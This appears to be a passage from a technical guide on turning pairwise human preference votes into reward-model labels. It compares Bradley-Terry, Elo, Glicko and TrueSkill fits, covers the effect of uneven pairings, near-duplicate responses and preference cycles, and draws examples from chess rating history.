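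One alternative is a soft label, which gives the reward model a probability p instead of a definite winner. If Δ is the reward model's score for X minus its score for Y, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

This loss is lowest when the model predicts a preference of p. Glicko's 77-point gap between X and Y would mean a 61% preference if both ratings were certain. Discounting the gap for the combined uncertainty of the two ratings reduces this to 58%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.31. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, however weak the evidence was.

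Another option is to keep the ordinary label and multiply its loss by a weight, which could run from 0 when either response is equally likely to be better to 1 when the order is certain. X's 59% chance of being better would give a weight of about 0.19. The label would then have less influence on the network, but it would still push the two scores apart without limit. Filtering goes further and removes every label below a chosen level of confidence, so a 90% threshold would remove the X–Y pair. It is easy to apply, but it tends to remove close pairs and leave the reward model with the obvious ones.

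Soft labels and weights deal with different kinds of uncertainty. A 58% soft label could come from X and Y, which have too few votes to show which is better, or from a thousand annotators who split 580 to 420. In the second case the annotators disagree, and 58% is a reliable target for the reward model. A project could handle both kinds by using the estimated split as the soft label and giving more weight to pairs with more votes.

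The reward model can also express uncertainty in its own output. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, instead of a single score. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is the probability that its rating is higher than the rejected one's:

$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \sum_{s} p_{\text{chosen}}(s) \sum_{s' < s} p_{\text{rejected}}(s')$$

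Such a model can represent a response that people disagree about. Suppose A has a 60% chance of a rating of 9 and a 40% chance of a 2, while B always gets a 7. A then beats B 60% of the time, although its average rating is 6.2. A single score per response could not represent both A's higher win rate and its lower average.

A 14-billion-parameter version averaged 67.0% on three reward-model benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model. The two were built on different language models, so the output format may not explain the whole difference. An optional training step uses responses labeled good, normal or bad, which ties the ratings to absolute quality as well as to which response won.

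The paper treats the spread of the ratings as a measure of the model's confidence. But the model is trained on ordinary preference labels, with a loss that pushes the chosen response's ratings towards the top of the scale and the rejected one's towards the bottom. A wide spread can develop when similar responses win in some labels and lose in others. It can't reflect how many votes each label had, because the training data doesn't include that number. A project would still need to encode the difference between X's one vote and Y's ten in the labels or their weights.

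## Uneven comparisons: who is compared with whom

Two responses can have the same number of votes but very different opponents, and this difference alone can decide which one a rating system ranks higher. The ten annotators in the Bradley-Terry example prefer A to B by 6–4, A to C by 6–4 and B to C by 9–1, and a fit to all 30 votes ranks B first. If nobody compares B with C, the fit ranks A first.

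Removing that pair removes B's best result, its 9–1 win over C. The fit can then match both remaining results exactly, with A ahead of both B and C by ln 1.5, or 0.41. The table shows other choices of pairs, with each pair's vote split unchanged.

| Votes on A–B | Votes on A–C | Votes on B–C | Result of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | B leads A by 0.15 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | A and B tie |
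| 10 | 10 | 0 | A leads B by 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | A leads B by 0.08 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | B leads A by 1.79 |

More votes don't help if the mix of pairs stays the same. A hundred annotators who never compare B with C would produce the same scores as ten. Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill share this problem because they estimate similar scores from the same pairs.

### Why the scores depend on the sample

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general version of this. They suppose that a project draws two responses to a prompt independently from a distribution π, and that a randomly chosen person picks the better one. With unlimited data, the best Bradley-Terry scores satisfy

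$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,P(y \succ z) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

for every response y, where P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. The fit therefore gets each response's average win rate right, but it may get individual pairs wrong as long as the errors cancel out.

The best-fitting reward depends on the sampling distribution unless preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose the fit understates how often response y beats y′ and balances this error by overstating how often y beats other responses. If y′ is then sampled more often, the first error gets more weight and the errors no longer cancel, so the scores have to change.

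This theorem is about scores, but the order can change too. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove that under this kind of sampling the fit ranks responses by their average win rate against π. For the ten annotators, A's average win rate minus B's is

$$0.1\,(\pi_A + \pi_B) - 0.3\,\pi_C$$

so B comes first if C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses, and A comes first if it makes up less.

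C's share is likely to fall during training, because reinforcement learning makes low-scoring responses rarer. If developers then collect new comparisons from the trained language model and refit the reward model, the top-scoring response could switch from B to A even though no one's preferences have changed.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer. With enough data, its prediction for A against B doesn't depend on how often C appeared. But the preference model doesn't give each response a score, so they need a different training method, one that aims for a language model whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any alternative.

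### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write several versions of the same answer. Suppose the model in the example writes two more responses that differ from B only in a synonym or two. The annotators split 5–5 between any two versions of B, and judge the new versions against A and C just as they judged B. If they compare every pair equally often, A wins 24 of its 40 votes and B wins 23, so A now ranks first.

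The copies hurt B because B can only tie with them, while A beats each of them 6–4. They also reduce C to a fifth of the responses, below the one-quarter threshold. Two copies of A would also put A first, by 22 votes to 21, but copies of C would extend B's lead.

Copies of one competitor can also distort the predicted gap between two others. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one B, a fit to all three pairs predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. They report a prediction of 63% with ten copies of B.

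Voting theorists call immunity to this problem independence of clones. Ranked pairs, the method OpenAssistant used to merge rankings, has this property, but the Borda rule doesn't. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the idea to responses that are similar but not identical. They call a method robust if the change in every score from adding a response shrinks to zero as that response gets closer to an existing one. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit with a ridge penalty is not robust in this sense.

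Their solution is to weight the fit. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together, and weight it by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply each comparison's loss term by the weights of both responses.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a square, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the third response lowers the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two weights hardly change.

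In the ten-annotator example, suppose the three versions of B share the weight that B would have had by itself. B's weighted win rate is then 60% and A's is 57%, the same as without the copies, so B stays first. These figures count a response as winning half the time against itself.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried both fits on answers to a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The researchers trained neural networks on two sets of comparisons, one with extra near-duplicates. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the original set, but art did in the set with near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the averages barely changed between the two sets.

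This shows that duplicates can change what a reward model favours, but not how often they do. Procaccia and colleagues say that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not fall into such distinct groups. Their proof also assumes that people give similar rewards to responses that are close together in the space. Adding the word "not" to a medical instruction might leave it close to the original in that space, but people would judge the two versions very differently.

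### How well the Bradley-Terry model fits real data

If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the choice of pairs would affect only the precision of the scores. Tang, Wang and Jin tested the model on eight datasets: chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone, the board game Renju and votes from Chatbot Arena.

They split each dataset in half at random and fitted ratings to the first half. They then fitted the second half twice, once with ordinary ratings and once with extra terms based on the first half. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the extra terms should improve the fit no more than chance would. The improvement was larger than that in all eight datasets, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for five of them, below 10⁻⁴ for tennis and Hearthstone, and 0.001 for Arena.

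The Arena result is less convincing than the others. The first version of the test did not reject the model for Arena or Hearthstone, so the researchers designed different extra terms for those two. Arena also had about 1.5 million votes, enough to detect a departure from the model too small to matter in practice.

They then compared how well different systems predicted each result before seeing it. Besides Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, they tried one that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles, and one that estimates a separate win rate for every pair. The table gives the average loss for five of the datasets. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693.

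| Data | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Several numbers per player | Win rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

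One of the three simple systems had the lowest loss on every dataset except Hearthstone, even though the model behind them was wrong. (Plain Elo was slightly worse than the several-number system on chess and clearly worse on Go, but TrueSkill beat both.)

Tang, Wang and Jin explain this by splitting the loss into the error that would remain even with the best possible ratings and the error from learning the ratings from limited data. With 1,000 players, Elo requires estimating 1,000 numbers, while the win-rate system requires almost 500,000. When each player has few games, the second kind of error outweighs the first, and the simpler model predicts better. Their simulations showed the same pattern. Elo did well when 1,000 players shared 100,000 games, but more complex systems could overtake it when only 100 players shared that many.

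There is far less data on the responses to a single prompt than in any of these datasets, so giving each response one score is sensible even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't quite fit. But a reward model learns from many prompts at once and may have enough data for a more complex model to help.

### A clear order that the fit gets wrong

Good predictions on the pairs that people actually compare don't guarantee a good ranking. Tang, Wang and Jin construct an example with five players whose true order is clear. Player 1 does at least as well as player 2 against every opponent, player 2 does at least as well as player 3, and so on. Only four pairs ever play, equally often:

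| Pair | How often the first player wins | Gap in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% | 4.6 |
| 2 against 4 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 4 against 5 | 51% | 0.04 |
| 3 against 5 | 99% | 4.6 |

The fit matches all four results. Because player 3 beats player 5 by a wide margin, and player 5 is almost as good as player 4, the fit puts player 3 far above player 4. Player 2 is only moderately above player 4, so it puts player 3 above player 2 by 3.7, which gives player 3 a 98% chance of beating player 2, even though player 2 would actually win 60% of their games.

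The mistake comes from assuming that score gaps add up. Players 4 and 5 are nearly equal, but player 3 would beat player 4 only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for player 5. The data don't show this because players 3 and 4 never meet.

Uncertainty estimates don't reveal the error either. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the 90% interval was 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2's score and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3's. Both players' Glicko rating deviations would also be small after thousands of games. These measures show how much the scores might change with more games of the same kind, but the error comes from missing games.

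In labelling, player 3 could be a response that annotators compared only with one containing an obvious factual error. Winning almost every vote in that comparison is weak evidence of how the response would do against a good answer.

### Uneven and balanced votes on language models

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared rating systems on two sets of human votes. The Chatbot Arena set has 244,978 comparisons of 57 models, spread very unevenly, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The other set, from an evaluation tool called SLAM, has 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

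They first looked for triples of models in which A won most of the votes against B, and B won most of the votes against C, and checked how often each system ranked A above B and B above C. They then fitted each system to three quarters of the votes and used it to predict the rest.

| | Arena (uneven) | SLAM (balanced) |
|---|---|---|
| Triples in order, Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% |
| Triples in order, Elo | 68% | 53% |
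| Triples in order, Glicko | 57% | 53% |
| Prediction score, Bradley-Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Prediction score, Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Prediction score, Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On the balanced data the systems nearly agree, as one would expect from the Borda theorem. The SLAM percentages are consistent with a total of 120 triples, which would mean Bradley-Terry kept only about five more in order than Elo. The rank correlations between the three systems were 0.93 to 0.99 on SLAM and 0.81 to 0.94 on Arena.

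On Arena, Bradley-Terry did best at preserving order and worst at prediction. The prediction score, F1, compares the number of wins a rating system predicts for a pairing with the actual number. If a system predicts 50 wins for a model that gets 61, the score is 0.90, even though the system may have ranked the right model higher. A system can therefore get the order right and still score low because the gaps between its ratings are the wrong size. The order matters more for a project that only needs preference labels.

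Daynauth and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry overrates models that rarely lose. Their example is gpt-4-turbo, which won 12,288 comparisons and lost 3,979. But 3,979 losses are not rare, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit always matches each model's total wins in the data it was fitted to. The low score may have more to do with how they ran the fit, perhaps including how it handled ties.

They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets because its rating deviation accounts for the greater uncertainty in the ratings of models with few comparisons. This addresses unequal numbers of votes but not unrepresentative opponents. They recommend Bradley-Terry for small datasets, which are closer to what a labelling project has.

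### Closed pools in chess

Chess players have long known that comparing ratings means little between groups that don't play each other. A famous case is Claude Bloodgood, an American serving a life sentence for murder. According to Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood*, his US rating was 2043 in the early 1960s, when he was also the rating statistician for Virginia's chess federation. He played many of his games against other prisoners, and by 1996 he was rated 2702, second in the country to the grandmaster Gata Kamsky. The Chessgames profile *claude frizzel bloodgood*, which gives that figure, considers his real strength almost certainly much lower.

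Under plain Elo, the average rating in a closed pool can't rise if every player has the same K-factor, because the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. Extra points have to come from somewhere else. Tartajubow's *Random Posts* (2018), a chess blog, blames the US federation, which had begun awarding bonus points to stop ratings from drifting down. A player could gain points just by entering a tournament. A post on Lichess repeats an allegation that Bloodgood collected points by beating prisoners who had recently acquired high ratings.

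Bloodgood denied manipulating the system. He said he was the strongest player in the only tournaments open to him, and he had warned the federation that closed pools could inflate ratings. The accounts of his motives are mostly second-hand, but whatever his motives were, the problem is that his rating placed him above grandmasters when hardly any games connected him to them.

The same thing can happen when a project collects responses in batches. Suppose annotators compare four responses from an old language model with each other, then do the same for four responses from a new model. If all eight start with an Elo rating of 1500, both batches will average 1500, even if every new response is better than every old one. The best old response will probably be rated higher than the worst new one, so a label based on those ratings would be wrong. Comparisons between batches fix this only if there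 are enough of them, because otherwise one or two votes would decide the order of every pair across the batches.

### Points from weak opponents

A top player can also gain points by repeatedly beating much weaker opponents. FIDE's 400-point rule made this easier by treating any larger rating gap as 400 points. The rule capped the favourite's expected score at 92% under FIDE's tables, so a grandmaster with K = 10 gained at least 0.8 points from every win, however weak the opponent.

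In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura won 11 games against players rated 2250 or lower in the Louisiana and Iowa state championships, and gained nine rating points. Chess.com's *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) says he played to reach a total of 40 games rather than to gain points, because 40 were required to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the world championship challenger.

Since 1 October 2025, FIDE has used the full rating gap for the roughly 70 players rated 2650 or above. It said the change would make ratings reflect performance against comparable opponents, and its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said it meant "no more farming".

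This was the fourth version of the rule in four years, as TarjeiJS, in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*, sets out:

| Period | Gaps above 400 points |
|---|---|
| Until December 2021 | Always count as 400 |
| January 2022 to February 2024 | Count as 400 in only one game per tournament |
| March 2024 to September 2025 | Always count as 400 |
| Since October 2025 | Count as 400 only for players rated below 2650 |

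The 2024 change and a one-off rating increase for about 350,000 players were part of a package meant to counter falling ratings, according to Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*.

Data from the statistician Jeff Sonas suggests that neither the old rule nor the new one gets the expected score right. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports Sonas's count of 199 games between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents below 2000, in which the favourites scored 96.5%. The old rule set their expected score at 92%, so they gained too many points. The new one sets it close to 100%, so they lose points for a normal result. A grandmaster with a typical score of 12.5 from 13 such games would have gained 5 points under the old rule and would lose 5 under the new one. Sonas suggests that a cap of 500 or 600 points would fit better.

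Because of the new rule, Nakamura soon lost 3.4 rating points despite scoring 5.5 out of 6 at a tournament in Canada, according to Chess.com's *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025).

FIDE has also decided to leave rapid and blitz games unrated when the players' ratings differ by at least 600 points and one player is above 2600 (*Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations*, 2024). It has removed part of the incentive as well, by dropping the place awarded by rating from the 2028 Candidates Tournament, according to ChessBase's *Qualification paths for 2028 Candidates* (2026).

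A project can accidentally give a response mostly weak opponents, for example by pairing it with cut-off or off-topic answers. The response's rating then depends heavily on labeling mistakes. Under ordinary Elo with K = 32, a response rated 400 points above its opponent gains 3 points from a win and loses 29 from a loss, so one misclick cancels about ten correct votes.

Sonas's figures support capping predicted preferences to allow for such mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues did. A labelling project could estimate the cap by occasionally showing annotators a good answer beside an obviously broken one. It could also follow FIDE's blitz rule and leave such pairs out of the ratings.

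### Choosing pairs by their current ratings

Some projects deliberately make the comparisons uneven to save votes. A Swiss tournament, for example, pairs items with similar running scores in each round, so few votes go to mismatched pairs.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, test this method and a variant that they call Swiss InfoGain. The variant estimates the probability p that one item beats another and prefers pairs with a high value of

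$$p\,(1-p)$$

which is an approximate measure of how much a vote would reveal. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.09 when p is 90%. Unlike the ordinary Swiss method, the variant can pair items from different score groups.

The simulation used 100 items with true values drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 200 Elo points. Two items of equal value tied a third of the time, and ties became rarer as the difference in value grew. Comparing every pair once took 4,950 comparisons and produced ratings that had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values. Swiss InfoGain did slightly better with a reported total of about 550 comparisons. With that many comparisons, only the two full Swiss methods consistently beat a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs.

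The saving may be smaller than that. In a later experiment, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say that Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 pairs on average, which is hard to reconcile with 550 pairs. If it used close to 2,500, it would save about half the comparisons instead of nearly nine tenths. The Bradley-Terry fit also ran for a fixed 20 steps, so it may not have reached its best scores. Comparing every pair repeatedly and counting wins eventually overtook Swiss InfoGain, at more than 15,000 comparisons.

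The simulation also assumes that every item has one true value, so all annotators would agree if they made no mistakes. When annotators want different things, choosing close pairs, which is meant only to save votes, can change which response wins. For the ten annotators, a full fit puts A and B closest together and B and C furthest apart, so an information-gain rule would select the A–B pair most often. Once that pair has more than 1.5 times as many votes as each of the other pairs, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks A, the majority's choice, first instead of B, the Borda winner.

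Swiss methods also make annotators wait for each round's results before starting the next, while a project can prepare random pairs in advance. For a single prompt, the saving is rarely worth it, because there are so few pairs that annotators can often judge each one the same number of times. If they can't, choosing pairs at random at least avoids systematically favouring any response.

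## Cycles: what happens when no order fits

Some sets of votes have no consistent order at all. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the results form a cycle, and no system that gives each response one number can reproduce it. A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. But the three score gaps always add up to zero:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

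The score differences A minus B, B minus C and C minus A can't all be positive, so every ranking of the three responses contradicts at least one vote. The ranking A, B, C contradicts only C's win over A, while C, B, A contradicts both A's win over B and B's win over C.

### One cycle in the four systems

Suppose the three votes arrive in the order A over B, B over C, C over A. With the usual starting values, and no ties in TrueSkill, the systems give these ratings:

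| System | A | B | C | Label, best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Elo, K = 32 | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 | C over A |
| Glicko, one rating period | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 | None |
| Glicko, one vote per period | 1411 | 1502 | 1513 | C over A |
| TrueSkill | 22.90 | 25.04 | 25.11 | C over A |

The Bradley-Terry fit ties the three responses, as does Glicko if all the votes go in one rating period.

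Elo breaks the tie by the order of the votes. A's win over B puts A at 1516 and B at 1484. B then beats C, which is 16 points ahead, and gains 16.7 points. C is now 33 points behind A, so its win over A is more surprising and earns 17.5 points. C, the last winner, therefore finishes first, and A, the last loser, finishes last. Starting the cycle with B's win over C changes the label to A over B, and starting it with C's win over A changes the label to B over C.

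Under Elo, C finishes 2.3 points ahead of A, which is enough to decide the label. When Glicko updates after every vote, C leads by 102 points, although both rating deviations are still above 260. TrueSkill produces a lead only because it uses an approximation. An exact calculation would rate the three responses equally.

The label C over A agrees with one of the votes. A project that keeps every pair from the final ranking does worse, because all three vote-by-vote methods rank the responses C, B, A, which contradicts the other two votes. Training directly on the votes avoids adding labels that contradict them. If the network could score each response freely, the loss would be lowest with all three scores equal.

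The Bradley-Terry tie depends on each pair getting the same number of votes. Suppose many annotators vote, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the A–B pair has twice as many votes as each of the others, A ranks first, with a score 0.16 above C's, even though C usually beats A. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) calls this kind of result an illusory ranking.

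Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that Elo's long-run ratings also depend on which pairs are compared, unless a single score per player fits the true win rates. In the 70% cycle, if nobody compares C with A, the ratings settle around the order A, B, C and predict that A would beat C 84% of the time. If nobody compares A with B, the order is B, C, A.

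### Measuring how cyclic the votes are

The simplest measure is the share of triples that form a cycle. It should be compared with a baseline, because deciding each pair by a coin flip would make a quarter of triples cyclic on average. The measure also ignores margins, so a cycle of three 51–49 results counts as much as a cycle of three 90–10 results. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) adds that the number of cyclic triples doesn't always rise as preferences move further from a consistent order.

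A more sensitive test uses the log odds of each result. Let ℓ_ij be the logarithm of the odds that people prefer response i to response j. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that one score per response can reproduce all the preferences if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of compared responses:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$$

The ten annotators from the Bradley-Terry example preferred A to B by 6–4, B to C by 9–1 and A to C by 6–4. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 2.20, so no set of scores fits. The majorities still rank A first, B second and C third, so the test can also fail without a cycle, when the gaps between responses don't add up.

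Okahara and colleagues describe three grades of consistency that help distinguish these cases. Suppose most people prefer i to j and most prefer j to k.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that at least half prefer i to k.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires the preference for i over k to be at least as strong as the weaker of the other two.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as strong as the stronger of the two.

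A cycle fails all three grades. The ten annotators' votes pass the moderate grade because the majority preferring A to C, 60%, is as large as the smaller of the other two majorities, the 60% preferring A to B. They fail the strong grade because it is smaller than the larger one, the 90% preferring B to C. Bradley-Terry scores always satisfy the strong grade, so they can't reproduce these votes.

The Hodge decomposition measures how much of the record one score per response can explain. When annotators have compared every pair of m responses, it gives each response the average of its log odds, counting 0 for the response against itself:

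$$s_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \ell_{ij}, \qquad \ell_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij}$$

The score gaps are the ordered part, and the remainder c is the cyclic part. For the ten annotators, the scores are 0.27 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.87 for C.

| Pair | Log odds | Ordered part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −1.14 | 0.73 |

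Rounding causes the small differences in the sums. The cyclic part has the same size at each step around the loop and accounts for 31% of the sum of the squared entries. That share would be 100% in the even 70% cycle and 0% in votes that fit the Bradley-Terry model.

B comes first here, as it does in the Bradley-Terry fit, because both methods average a response's results over its opponents. The scores differ somewhat because Hodge averages log odds while Bradley-Terry matches win totals. Xing shows that the two methods give nearly the same scores when all preferences are close to 50–50.

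Counting cyclic triples can miss cycles when some pairs are never compared. If annotators compare four responses only in a ring (A with B, B with C, C with D, D with A), no three responses have all been compared with each other, but the preferences around the ring can still form a cycle. The loop sum would detect it.

### Judging noise or real preferences

One view is that cycles are mostly mistakes that a rating system should remove. Sparse votes strongly support this view. Asking one of the ten annotators at random about each pair gives a cycle 24% of the time, and more votes would make these cycles disappear. Until more votes are collected, it is reasonable to report a tie or, when the margins differ, to get an order from ranked pairs, which skips the weakest win in a loop.

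The opposing view is that some cycles would remain however many votes were collected. Okahara and colleagues cite a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky as evidence that human judgments can be inconsistent. Some of Tversky's subjects chose by the size of the prize when two gambles were similar, but by the chance of winning when they were very different. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), similarly attributes cycles in preferences between responses to people judging different comparisons by different qualities.

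For example, suppose A is slightly clearer but slightly less accurate than B, and B is slightly clearer but slightly less accurate than C. Readers don't notice the small differences in accuracy, so they prefer A to B and B to C for clarity. The difference in accuracy between A and C is large enough to notice, so they prefer C to A. Asking more readers would not remove the cycle, because there is an understandable reason for each choice.

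Cycles can also appear when votes from annotators who are each consistent are combined. If one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2–1. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise votes alone can't identify the different types of annotator behind such data, but rankings of three or more responses can. A project that records who cast each vote can at least check whether individual annotators contradict themselves. If they don't, discarding the cycle as noise would hide a real disagreement between them.

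Xing's model adds limited attention to the possible causes. Annotators look for the difference in quality between two responses, but some differences are harder to see than others:

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j)$$

R is the value a careful reader would give each response, β is how much attention annotators give that pair, and η is a habit such as favouring the longer answer. A 50–50 split can mean that the two responses are equally good, or that one is much better in a way annotators missed. A Bradley-Terry fit treats both cases as a small gap in quality.

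In Xing's main example, A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C, but annotators see the difference between B and C far more easily than the other differences. At one setting, they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. These are almost exactly the ten annotators' figures, and the Bradley-Terry fit again puts B first. That ranking is arguably a fair compromise for the ten annotators, but it is an error in Xing's example. You can't tell from the vote totals which explanation is right, and Xing proves that more votes of the same kind wouldn't settle it.

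Varying attention can't produce a full cycle by itself, since every majority still favours the better response. A cycle also requires a judging habit, such as favouring longer answers whenever annotators can't see a difference in accuracy. Length may then decide two comparisons and accuracy the third. More votes would confirm the cycle even though a judging error causes it, so giving annotators more time or help with checking facts would be a better remedy.

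Xing also measured the cyclic part of real votes, using a dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Removing ties and model pairs with fewer than 100 non-tied votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total. Xing then simulated votes from a fitted Bradley-Terry model 2,000 times, giving each pair as many votes as it had in the real data. Noise alone produced an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of runs (p = 0.008).

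Noise could therefore account for more than half of the cyclic share, but probably not all of it. The rest is small. After a correction for noise, giving each model a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. The part beyond noise was largest for coding prompts, where judging may take more attention. Xing warns that pooling votes across prompts and annotators can itself create a cyclic part. Ratings for a single prompt avoid the first kind of pooling but usually still combine votes from different annotators.

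### Cycles in chess and other games

Games offer far more data than labelling, and cycles in games plausibly arise because one style of play can counter another. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) drew on databases of more than a billion online games. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, averaged the results between each pair of bands, and counted the three-way cycles passing through each band. Cycles were most common between about 1300 and 1700, in every year and on both sites they examined. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that many players get stuck at this level because they meet so many styles that can counter theirs.

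The cycles here are between rating bands, not individual players. Neighbouring bands are almost equal in strength, and Sanjaya and colleagues counted any average above zero as a win, so small random differences can create cycles. They also filled in missing match-ups with Elo's predictions, which never contain cycles. That alone would produce fewer cycles in bands with few games, and cycles peak where the number of players does.

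Other studies found a similar pattern. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) summarises earlier work on a range of games, which found that cycles were most common among players of middling skill, rarer among weak players and rarest among the strongest. *JiangJun* (2023) found evidence of cycles in people's online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The largest figure comes from the strategy game StarCraft II. In the best-predicting model in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025), more than 70% of triples of players violate stochastic transitivity. These triples need not be cycles, because the paper's definition requires a higher-ranked player to do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, which is much stricter than requiring a majority order. The ten annotators' votes violate it too, because A beats B but C does better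 against A than against B.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) argues that the main problem in real games is usually that score gaps don't add up consistently from one pair of players to the next. In its example, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, while player 2 easily beats player 3. Elo ranks player 2 first for a wide range of such win rates, even though player 1 beats both of the others. The ten annotators' votes are an example of this problem.

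Evidence from games shows that real cycles are possible, but it is weak evidence of how common they are in judgments of text, because a response can't change its strategy to suit an opponent. The problem in Bertrand and colleagues' example may matter more for labelling than cycles do, because it can reverse a label even when majority preferences put the responses in a clear order.

### Ratings with more than one number

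A rating system can represent a cycle if it gives each item more than one number. Multidimensional Elo, from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), keeps the ordinary rating r and adds at least two more numbers, a and b. With one such pair, the predicted win rate is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j\big)$$

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the expression in brackets (it is antisymmetric), so the two win rates always add up to 100%.

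The model represents the cycle when all three responses have the same r and their (a, b) points lie on a circle of radius 1, with A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. The extra term is then sin 120° = 0.87 for A against B, B against C and C against A, so each response beats the next one 70% of the time.

Bertrand and colleagues' disc ratings drop r and use only two numbers, u and v:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)$$

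They prove that, apart from borderline cases, the predictions from one such pair of numbers are either entirely ordered or entirely cyclic. Plot each item as the point (u, v). If the points surround the origin, all the items belong to one cycle. If they don't, there is a consistent order, and it is possible to choose the numbers so that every v is positive. The formula then becomes

$$u_i v_j - v_i u_j = v_i v_j\left(\frac{u_i}{v_i} - \frac{u_j}{v_j}\right)$$

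The ratio u/v sets the order, and v controls how decisive an item's results are. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* describes the two scores as skill and consistency.

This form can reproduce the ten annotators' votes exactly. One solution gives A, B and C ratios of 2, 1 and 0, with v equal to 0.19, 2.10 and 1.05. A ranks first, so a disc rating would label A over B, whereas Bradley-Terry labels B over A. A's low v keeps all its results close to 50–50. The perfect fit is not evidence that the model is right, because the model uses six numbers to match three results.

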